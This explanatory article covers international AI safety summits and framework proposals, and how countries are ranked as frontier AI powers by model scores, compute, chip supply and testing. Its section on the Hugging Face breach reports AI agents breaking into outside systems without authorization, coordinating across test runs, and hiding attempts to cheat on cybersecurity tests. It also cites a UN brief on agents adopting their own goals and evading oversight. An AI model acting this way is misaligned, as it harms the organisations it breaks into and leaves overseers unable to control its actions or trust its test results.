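# Proposals for an international AI safety framework, and the dispute over which countries count as frontier AI powers

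## What frontier AI is and how governments came to seek a joint framework

An international AI safety framework is a set of commitments between governments, binding or not, on the safety of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Heads of government have proposed several since September 2026. The leaders of Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models that month, and the Paris Call followed President Emmanuel Macron's meeting of 9 November. Britain wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a Manchester Compact in November 2027. Developers in the United States and China build nearly all of these systems, and neither country has signed the Call for Control or the Paris Call.

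The proposals come with a dispute over which countries should take part. A frontier AI power is a country among the leaders in AI, but governments and researchers use different criteria to identify one. The choice of criterion determines which countries negotiate and whose absence matters.

### The basic terms

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached at the time. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, from writing software to summarising a contract. Official definitions of the frontier differ slightly. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", along with some narrow systems that could cause harm. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a policy database's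 copy of a pledge that companies made six months later, omits the narrow systems and the word "today's". Read literally, the earlier wording sets the threshold at the most advanced models of November 2023, which developers in several countries have since passed. Under the later wording, the threshold rises as the leading models improve, so a developer whose models stay the same can stop qualifying as a frontier developer.

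Developers train such a model with a program that adjusts a vast set of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model does well on its training data. Compute is the processing power used to train the model and then to run it. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Compute interests diplomats because it comes from chips and data centres, which outsiders can count more easily than they can measure a model's abilities.

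An open-weight model has trained parameters, called weights, that the developer has published so that anyone can run and change the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and can cut off a user's access or shut down the whole service. Nobody can recall weights after they are published, so a promise to withdraw a dangerous open-weight model means little.

An AI safety institute (some governments prefer "security") is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain set up the first in 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute, or AISI.

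Commitments on AI can take the form of treaties, political declarations or company pledges. A treaty is binding under international law on the states that join it, usually after each has ratified it at home. A political declaration states a shared intention of leaders or ministers but is not legally binding, so a government that abandons it risks only its reputation. In a company pledge, only the firms make a promise, even if a government announces it. The AI summits of 2023 to 2026 produced declarations and pledges but no treaty.

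### Four summits

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The countries attending, including the United States and China, agreed in a declaration that frontier models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or a failure of control. They singled out risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, while each government would write its own national policies, which could differ. The declaration said developers had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety testing but placed no binding obligations on them. The more durable results were the new AI Safety Institute and a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, both of which a British minister described to the UK Parliament. The report was to be led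 by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern machine learning.

At the second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, governments tried to define the risks more precisely. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains three texts. A small group of leaders signed the first two, the declaration and a statement of intent to build an international network of safety institutes. In the third, a larger group of ministers described two sorts of severe risk. A model might meaningfully help people outside any government who want chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would count as severe without safeguards, and hoped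 to have proposals ready before the next summit. China did not sign any of the three texts.

Sixteen companies made their own pledge in Seoul, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whose mechanism later proposals borrow. Each company assesses a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explains in advance what it will do as a model approaches them. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company will not develop or deploy the model. The weakness is that each company both sets the thresholds and judges whether its model has crossed them. It takes advice from its home government "as appropriate", and it may withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

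Each company pledged to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Ten months after that deadline, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten of them are among the original sixteen named in a UK government press release. The other six, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates and China's Zhipu.ai, are not on METR's list. The pledge did change the written policies of most of the largest American developers, but the companies that missed the deadline broke no law.

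The Paris meeting of 10 and 11 February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and safety took up far less of it than of the earlier summits. The main priorities in its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) were access, jobs, energy, open markets and international coordination. A group of countries launched a platform to support public-interest AI. One short paragraph of the statement praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The statement does not include the severe-risk thresholds that ministers had hoped to bring to Paris.

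The United States and Britain did not sign the summit's declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a British spokesperson said it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off. Washington also reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

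India held the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Its declaration (Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) has the widest backing of the four, including from both the United States and China. It is also the weakest, since it does not contain the words "frontier", "risk" or "safety" and its initiatives are voluntary. They include a charter on spreading access to AI, a shared library of tools for trustworthy AI, and a network of scientific institutions. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes two further promises that companies made at the summit: to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, and to test models better in under-represented languages. Both are useful, but neither would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk,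 told Nolan that attendees had discussed loss of control and national security informally with more urgency than ever, but that the official outcome did not reflect this. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who wants binding international agreements, was more positive and took the existence of any commitments as a good sign.

The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations are the only ones in the AI summit series that both the United States and China signed. Neither declaration sets a threshold.

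### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

Meanwhile, the United Nations was developing its own arrangements, which included every member state. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly adopted the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. The resolution created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

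The panel has forty members, who serve three-year terms. They assess and synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, as Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel* reported. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments and other interested parties discuss cooperation and compare practices. Neither body is responsible for making rules, inspecting laboratories or ordering companies to stop. Diplomats also limited both to the non-military domain, according to the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, a negotiating draft from July 2025. That boundary is hard to maintain because a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software is useful to both banks and armies.

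The panel released its first, preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the central difficulty was that policymakers need evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that science could not currently guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grew.

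### The Hugging Face breach

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks on its own for a user, whereas a chatbot only answers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. Around 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and coordinated across separate test runs, according to Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*, which dates the whole episode to between May and July. The agents entered systems without authorization, including an OpenAI research cluster, and some hid their attempts to cheat on their cybersecurity tests.

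OpenAI's rival Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported that month. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

On 21 September the UN panel published a brief on the breach, its first on a single theme. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, summarises the brief's two lessons. The default lesson is one of ordinary negligence, since basic cybersecurity had lapsed and safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities. The graver concern is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly violate safety instructions and hide what they are doing. If negligence explains the breach, companies can apply practices already familiar to banks and airlines,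 and a competent national regulator can require them to do so. If training is at fault, safeguards that work today may fail against agents that can understand and plan around them, and no country has a proven remedy to write into law.

The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. It declined to predict a severe case but refused to treat that uncertainty as reassurance. It concluded that the governance problem was moving from models to agents and that a local failure could spread across borders. Ministers meeting in Seoul had described much the same danger two years earlier, when they wrote of models that circumvent safeguards and deceive people, but only in 2026 was there an outside victim.

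The panel's account should be read with some caution, because the panel's job is to assess existing evidence and it cannot compel companies to hand over records. UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to engage with the brief, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, but any such help would be voluntary.

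### September 2026

The Call for Control appeared on the same day as the panel's brief, so the brief is unlikely to have prompted it. The breach had been public since July, and the General Assembly's opening week gave leaders an occasion to respond. Ireland's head of government, Micheál Martin, said in The Journal's *'We will slow down as much as necessary'* that quite a number of states were now concerned by what they had been reading in recent weeks. He did not single out the breach, which was not the only AI news at the time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had both called for slower development, as ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) noted on the eve of their appearance in New York.

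The Security Council first discussed AI in 2023. On 23 September 2026 it heard from Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face at a meeting chaired by the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. Altman said that the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone". Amodei made the most specific proposals. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he called for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, stronger evaluation and verification, and international reporting of serious safety incidents. Delangue drew a different lesson from the attack on Hugging Face, arguing that attacks might increasingly come from closed, proprietary systems while defenders would rely on open ones, according to Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council on Risks* (2026).

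These executives have a commercial stake in the debate. Common standards would bind a laboratory's competitors as well as the laboratory itself, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. Still, executives seldom ask for government oversight of their own products, and their warnings made it harder for ministers to dismiss the danger as a worry of people outside the industry.

The governments present agreed on less. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Barrot wanted an international framework to regulate AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, opposed a global regulator and wanted to limit cooperation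 to exchanging best practices. A day earlier, Guterres had urged the General Assembly to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, and President Donald Trump had rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

### What a framework needs

A joint framework needs members, but the summit texts that both the United States and China supported have been the vaguest about what anyone must do. It also needs promises precise enough to show when a government or company has broken them. The Seoul thresholds were meant to become promises of this kind. Shared tests are needed so that "dangerous" means the same thing in every country, along with a way to report incidents when the tests miss something. A state that slows its own developers will also want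 to check that its rivals have done the same, and none of the four summit declarations gives governments a way to check one another. Finally, countries need reasons to take part. Those with the most capable models need the strongest reasons because they have the most to give up.

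## How a country's place at the AI frontier is measured

Companies train frontier models, so anyone who ranks countries has to decide how much of a company's work to credit to a state. Analysts mostly use one of four criteria:

- the best model that the country's developers have trained
- the compute that sits in the country or belongs to its firms
- control of an input that other countries cannot readily replace, such as lithography machines, advanced chips or memory
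- the state's own ability to test models

The criteria measure different kinds of influence. A government whose companies train the best models can order those companies to withhold a model. A country with plentiful compute could train or run such models later. A country that controls an essential input can slow foreign developers even if it trains no models itself, and one with good testers can check developers' claims.

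### The best model

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models eventually score close to full marks on any single benchmark, which then can no longer distinguish between them. The index's units are arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

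A gap in points is usually easier to grasp as a lag in months, which is the time between the leader first reaching a score and the follower reaching it. If the leading models gain about 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, a 5-point gap is a lag of 4 months. Epoch AI estimates the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year, which makes the same gap about 4.3 months.

The scores below all come from one version of the index, with data as of 1 September 2026. The lags are worked out from the release dates.

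| Country | Best model | Released | Score (90% interval) | First US model to reach that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | – | – |
| China | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 months |
| France | Mistral Medium 3.5 (Mistral AI) | 28 April 2026 | 142.5 (139.7–145.3) | o1, 17 December 2024 | 16.4 months |

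The gap between China and the United States is much smaller than the gap between France and China. In July 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba passed the score that France's Mistral reached nine months later.

These lags are approximate. Capability rises in jumps as developers release models, so the exact day American capability passed 157.3 is unknown. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways to estimate the lag: count from the release of the next leading model above the follower's score, count from the one below, or fit a smooth line through the leaders' scores. The table counts from the model above, which gives the shortest lag. Counting from the model below, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex of 5 February, gives China a lag of 5.4 months, and Epoch's trend line gives a little over five.

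The French figure is more sensitive to small score changes, because OpenAI's o1 beats Mistral Medium 3.5 by less than a fifth of a point. If Epoch's next revision moved Mistral just above o1, the count would start from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and France's lag would drop from sixteen months to thirteen. Epoch does revise its scores. GPT-5.5 Pro has 159.4 points in the data for Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models and 161.7 in the September version, a difference equal to about two months of progress. *The Epoch Brief* reported a record 174 points for Claude Fable 5.2 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Subtracting Kimi K3's 157 from that score would be misleading, because the two scores come from different versions and Moonshot has since released a newer model.

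Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's yearly AI Index, put the distance between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3% and called that the lowest on record. A percentage is a poor guide when the scale's zero point is arbitrary. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3 is also about 3% below Claude Fable 5, but GPT-4, which is more than three years older, is only 22% below Claude Fable 5.

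Averages over a longer period depend less on any one release. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. For 2026, Epoch AI instead measured the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones, and found an average of four months, or 8 points. At 14 or 15 points a year, 8 points would equal about six and a half months, so the yearly rate converts points to months only roughly over short periods. The gap between open-weight and closed models is also an imperfect measure of the gap between Chinese and American ones. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but Alibaba sold its Qwen3-Max only as an online service, and OpenAI has published the weights of some smaller models.

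The gap in one dangerous skill can be wider than the gap in general scores. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The new figure is based on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI made no special effort to draw out their best performance, so they are probably slightly stronger than the results show. The seven-month figure also comes from only a few long simulated attacks. AISI warned against assuming that open-weight models would soon repeat the large jump that two American models had made in April 2026.

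A government worried mainly about cyberattacks would see a larger American lead than the general index suggests. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), asked Kimi K3 to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious result, while the leading American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps and the best American models 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes called the results preliminary, and their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 relies on the browser test alone.

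Places in these tables also change quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by September in the ranking by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, The New Indian Express reported. By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on that company's index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. The gap may have widened partly because Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, and Chinese models did worse on some of the added tests. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that China's lag could grow to nine months, as Washington restricts rented chips and American companies make their models harder to copy.

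Lag also does not measure how well the follower would do alone. A developer a few months behind can train on a leader's outputs, adopt methods that the leader has already shown to work, or read its researchers' blog posts. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind and estimates that the gap would be thirteen or fourteen months without such help. The second figure is a guess about a hypothetical situation, but it matters for a framework because it bears on whether China would take the lead if American companies slowed down.

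The number of notable models a country produces indicates roughly how broad its AI development is, but a country can have many without having one at the frontier. Caixin Global reported that the latest AI Index lists 50 notable models from American developers and 30 from Chinese developers. Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* gives 2024 totals of 40 for the United States, 15 for China and 3 for Europe.

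### Compute

The United States is further ahead in compute than in models. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues, which leaves roughly 18% for all other countries. Segal, who used an earlier measure based on clusters of graphics chips, gives about 75% and 15% for May 2025. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American computing power at roughly sixteen times China's. The United States leads China in all three estimates, but the size of its lead is uncertain because the ratios range from about five to one to sixteen to one.

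Such disagreement arises partly because compute can belong to a country in more than one sense. A data centre in Malaysia might belong to an American company and rent its chips to a Chinese one. Those chips count as Malaysian by location and American by ownership. Neither method counts them towards China's total, even though a Chinese developer uses them to train its model. According to Tom's Hardware, it is an open secret that data centres across Asia have rented capacity to Chinese companies, a practice that the US Commerce Department has since restricted. Location and ownership both matter to a safety framework because the host government can send inspectors or cut the power, while the owner's home government can put pressure on the company.

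Compute is also a better measure of what a country could do than of what it has done. Epoch estimates that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, though it labels the estimate speculative. Moonshot probably used about 6 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, which came out six months later. By these estimates, Grok 4 took more than eighty times as much compute, yet the two models score 147.4 and 148.2 in Epoch's data on open and closed models. Later developers can train comparable models with less compute because methods improve and because they can learn from the leaders. Nobody has shown that these advantages can also get them to a new frontier first.

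A country's share of compute can change within a few years. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that pace, more than half of all capacity ever installed is less than a year old. A government that started buying chips at very large scale could raise its share quickly, if American companies agreed to sell to it and the US government allowed the sales.

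### Indispensable inputs

Some countries matter because of what they sell to developers elsewhere. The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells the machines that print the finest chip circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Taiwan's TSMC uses them to make most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia designs in California. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the very fast stacked memory these chips need, and the American company Micron is the main alternative. Japanese firms supply many of the chemicals and tools that chip factories use.

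An input is indispensable if the buyer cannot replace it within the period that matters. Whether it can do so depends on the buyer and changes over time. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, is trying to move from foreign chips to Huawei's and is rewriting its software to suit them. If DeepSeek succeeds, Taiwan and the United States will have less influence over it. A supplier that cuts off a customer gives it a strong reason to find or build a substitute, so using this power tends to weaken it.

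A single country rarely has sole control over a key part of the chip supply chain. The chipmaking machines sold by the Dutch company ASML contain a light source made in California and mirrors from Germany, which is part of why the United States has had a say in where ASML sells them. The Netherlands could slow almost any country's chip industry, but it could not order a developer to withdraw a frontier model, because no Dutch company has one.

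According to Segal, what he calls middle AI powers hope to depend less on Washington and Beijing by becoming strong in one part of the supply chain, whether chips, energy, data centres or talent. These powers include the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea. He doubts that the strategy will be enough, because they may never catch up if training keeps getting more expensive and AI systems begin to improve themselves.

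### The ability to test models

The ability to test models is the only criterion that measures the state instead of its companies. Britain does best on it relative to its size. Britain's AISI and the US agency CAISI published their joint results on Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. A government that can test models has its own evidence for judging a developer's claim that a model is safe, or another government's claim that a foreign model is dangerous.

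Testers need skilled staff, compute and access to the models. For the Kimi K3 comparison, AISI and CAISI ran the closed American models with their safeguards switched off, which outsiders can do only with the developer's help. A country with excellent testers could therefore lose much of its standing if American companies stopped cooperating. This risk does not apply to open-weight models, which testers can run without anyone's permission.

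Japan, South Korea, Canada, France and India have all set up AI safety institutes or something close to one. Merely having an institute is much weaker evidence of a country's place at the frontier than a published test of a frontier model. A ranking that counted institutes would put Britain level with countries that have tested far less.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, but its parent company, Alphabet, is American. Britain's place on the model criterion depends almost entirely on whether DeepMind's models are counted as British or American.

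If Google DeepMind counts as British, Britain's best score in the September version of Epoch's index is 157.1, for Gemini 3.7 Flash. That is practically level with China's best score, and the first American model from another company to reach it did so about five months earlier. If Google DeepMind doesn't count, Britain's best entry is Stable Beluga 2, at 116.8. Stability AI, another London company, built that model by further training one from Meta, an American company, and released it in July 2023.

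Epoch AI has not been consistent about which country it credits for Google DeepMind's models. Its comparison of the United States and China lists the company under both the United States and Britain. Its data on open and closed models lists only the United States, and the data for its study of how fast AI is improving lists Britain first. The choice affects one of Epoch's best-known findings, that every model at the frontier since 2023 was developed in the United States. Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 both set records on the index. If those models were credited to Britain, it would have led the index twice, for about two weeks and then for about three.

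For a framework, what matters in practice is which government could make the company stop. British law covers Google DeepMind's London offices and staff, but Alphabet decides what Google releases and could move work to California if it disliked a British rule. The United States has the stronger claim because it has authority over Alphabet as a whole, though Britain has more influence over Google DeepMind than a count by ownership suggests. It is safest to state Britain's position both with and without Google DeepMind. Anyone adding up national totals also has to avoid counting Gemini twice.

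### Composite rankings

A composite ranking turns several measures into one list. The compiler picks indicators, such as research papers, investment or data centres, and converts each to a common scale, often from 0 to 100. Each indicator gets a weight, which is its share of the total. A country's score is the sum of its indicator values multiplied by their weights:

score = (weight₁ × value₁) + (weight₂ × value₂) + … , where the weights add up to 1.

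The best-known measure is Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool. It covers 36 countries with 42 indicators in eight groups, and a panel of experts sets the weights, according to *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024). Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* reports that the groups cover public opinion and government policy as well as research, economic strength and infrastructure. The result describes how much AI activity of all kinds a country has.

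Stanford HAI, the university institute that runs the tool, ranked the United States first, China second, Britain third, France sixth and South Korea seventh in the November 2024 edition. India and the United Arab Emirates completed the top five, according to Stanford HAI's *USA, China und Vereinigtes Königreich führen das globale KI Ranking*. A year later India was third. The news site Aigazine gives the scores as 78.6 for the United States, 37.0 for China and 21.6 for India. These scores are more informative than the ranks because they show that China has less than half the American score and that India is closer to China than China is to the United States. The next update is due by the end of 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2026 Annual Report* (2026).

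Stanford lets users change the weights, and its Stanford HAI page for the tool says that the standard ones reflect the AI Index team's view of what matters. Users can also compare countries per person, which helps small rich countries. A small invented example shows how much the weights can do. Suppose that two imaginary countries, Arden and Belmark, have these values out of 100:

| Invented example | Arden | Belmark |
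|---|---|---|
| Best model | 80 | 40 |
| Research | 40 | 70 |
| Use of AI in business | 30 | 60 |
| Score with equal weights | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| Score with half the weight on models | 57.5 | 52.5 |

Belmark ranks ahead of Arden if the three indicators are weighted equally, but Arden leads if models count for half and the other two indicators for a quarter each. The order changes when the weight on models passes about 43%, and a reasonable person could choose a weight on either side of that.

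The choice of indicators can matter even more than the weights. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index*, an opinion article, ranks countries by the strength of their AI economies, meaning AI at work in factories, ports, hospitals and power systems. China comes first, South Korea second and Sweden third. The United States is tenth, behind Finland and Taiwan. The index deliberately does not rank countries by AI capability, and it would be absurd as a list of frontier AI powers. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian argues that people in the American debate about China treat strengths in other areas as evidence about the frontier, although many of those strengths contribute little to frontier progress.

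### Twelve countries compared

The table applies the four criteria to twelve countries that often come up in discussions of a framework. The model scores come from Epoch's September 2026 version, and the compute figures from Bogaart and colleagues' count by location.

| Country | Best model on Epoch's index | Share of compute since 2022 | Indispensable input | State testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
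| United States | 162.5 | About 72% | AI chip design, some memory and chip-making tools | Publishes tests of frontier models |
| China | 157.3 | About 10% | Refined rare earths | Regulators review public AI services |
| Britain | 157.1 with Google DeepMind, 116.8 without | Part of the other 18% | Processor designs (Arm, under Japanese ownership) | Publishes tests of frontier models |
| France | 142.5 | Part of the other 18% | None comparable | Has an institute |
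| South Korea | Not listed | Part of the other 18% | Fast memory | Has an institute |
| Japan | Not listed | Part of the other 18% | Chip-making materials and tools | Has an institute |
| India | Not listed | Part of the other 18% | None comparable | Has an institute |
| Canada | Not listed | Part of the other 18% | None comparable | Has an institute |
| Israel | Not listed | Part of the other 18% | None comparable | No prominent institute |
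| UAE | 111.7 (2023 model) | Part of the other 18% | None comparable | No prominent institute |
| Netherlands | Not listed | Part of the other 18% | Lithography machines | Partly through the EU's AI Office |
| Taiwan | Not listed | Part of the other 18% | Manufacture of advanced chips | No prominent institute |

"Not listed" means that Epoch has no score for a model from that country. Among the unlisted countries, South Korea, Japan, India, Canada and Israel all have developers that train models, and some of these developers may be close to Mistral or ahead of it. The UAE's score is out of date, since its newest model on the index came out in May 2024. Epoch would probably have tested these countries' models if they had come near the frontier, so the gaps in the list are mild evidence that they did not.

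The United States is the only country that clearly qualifies as a frontier AI power on all four criteria. China is second in models and compute in every estimate here, but it still depends on foreign technology for the best chips, and outsiders know less about how its government tests for severe risks. No other country is strong in both models and compute, even if Britain gets full credit for Google DeepMind. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly concludes that no middle power can on its own match American or Chinese capabilities.

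The usual phrase "the two frontier powers" relies on an unstated cut-off for how far a country's developers can trail the leader. If the limit is three months, only the United States qualifies. A limit of six months also includes China, and Britain if Gemini counts as British. A limit of about a year and a half adds France. All of these limits are defensible, and a few months' change in any developer's release schedule could alter the result.

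Which country ranks third depends entirely on the criterion. France has the best claim if the criterion is having a listed model from a company that is neither American nor Chinese. Britain's claim rests on government testing or on Google DeepMind. India came third in Stanford's 2025 ranking despite having no models on Epoch's index. On inputs, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would all rank above France.

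The criterion should depend on what members would promise. A pause in training frontier models would achieve little without the United States and China, whatever the other ten countries did. An agreement to track advanced chips would need Taiwan, and probably the Netherlands and South Korea, though none of the three has a model on Epoch's index. Common testing could start with Britain and the United States, which already run tests together.

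## The countries that leaders and summits name, and who disputes the lists

Heads of government rarely rank AI powers in public, but their choices of whom to invite to a summit and whom to ask for a signature show which countries they thought they needed. The lists have changed considerably since 2023, and some governments have objected to where others placed them.

### Bletchley's list and its inner group

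Rishi Sunak came close to defining such a list in a speech on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. He defended his invitation to China by saying that a serious strategy had to try to engage "all of the world's leading AI powers". Liz Truss, his predecessor, had asked him to withdraw the invitation because she thought Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. They disagreed over whether Britain should discuss safety with a strong rival it distrusted, not over how advanced China was.

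China attended the Bletchley summit. Computer Weekly counted 28 governments and the European Union as backers of the summit's declaration, including Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and the Philippines.

A much smaller group met on the second day. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* called its members "leading AI nations" and announced that they and the main developers had agreed to test frontier models before and after release, with a role for governments. The members were the G7 countries (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States), three of their close partners (Australia, Singapore and South Korea) and the EU. Neither China nor the United Arab Emirates was a member, although the UAE had released its own large open-weight model two months earlier and Australia had nothing comparable.

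"Leading" therefore seems to have meant trusted at least as much as technically advanced. Trust mattered in practice because governments that test models for national security risks may have to share secrets, such as which requests get a model to help with a weapon.

The same ten countries and the EU issued the leaders' declaration in Seoul in May 2024. Twenty-seven nations and the EU backed the ministers' statement there, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. Compared with the Bletchley list, the ministers' list lacked Brazil, China and Ireland and added Mexico and New Zealand.

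Later summit hosts were less selective. About sixty countries and organisations, including China and India, signed the Paris summit's statement in February 2025. More than eighty endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, so being on either list is almost no evidence of a country's AI capacity.

### Appeals that leave the leading countries unnamed

The Call for Control does not name any countries as frontier AI powers. It makes one request to companies, one to "governments and regional organisations" and one to UN member states. The Paris Call contains promises by "policy makers, researchers and developers" and also does not mention where the most capable models come from. The omission was probably deliberate, because both texts are open to new signatories and singling out the United States and China would have made it harder for either country to join.

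Journalists named the countries instead. The Jakarta Post called the United States and China "AI superpowers" in its report on the Call for Control. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* described them as the global leaders in AI, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* as the world's two main AI powers. None of the three gave a criterion for "power" or "leader". Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter*, about an earlier appeal by scientists and former politicians, was more exact, describing the two as the countries behind the most powerful models.

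Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has in effect proposed a list by choosing the G20 as the forum for safety standards, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026). The G20's main attraction is that it includes both the United States and China. Eight of the twelve countries compared in the previous section are members. Israel, the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates are not, although the Netherlands is represented indirectly through the EU. Norway is not a member either.

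### Rival claims

Few governments dispute that the United States and China rank first and second in AI. Several others claim third place, citing different criteria.

President Lee Jae-myung of South Korea took office in June 2025 after promising to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. His promise implied that South Korea was not there yet and that only one of the three places was open. His government has since paid for computing power and supported Korean companies that train their own general-purpose models, so it plainly has the model criterion in mind. South Korea would have a much stronger claim today based on the memory chips that SK Hynix and Samsung make.

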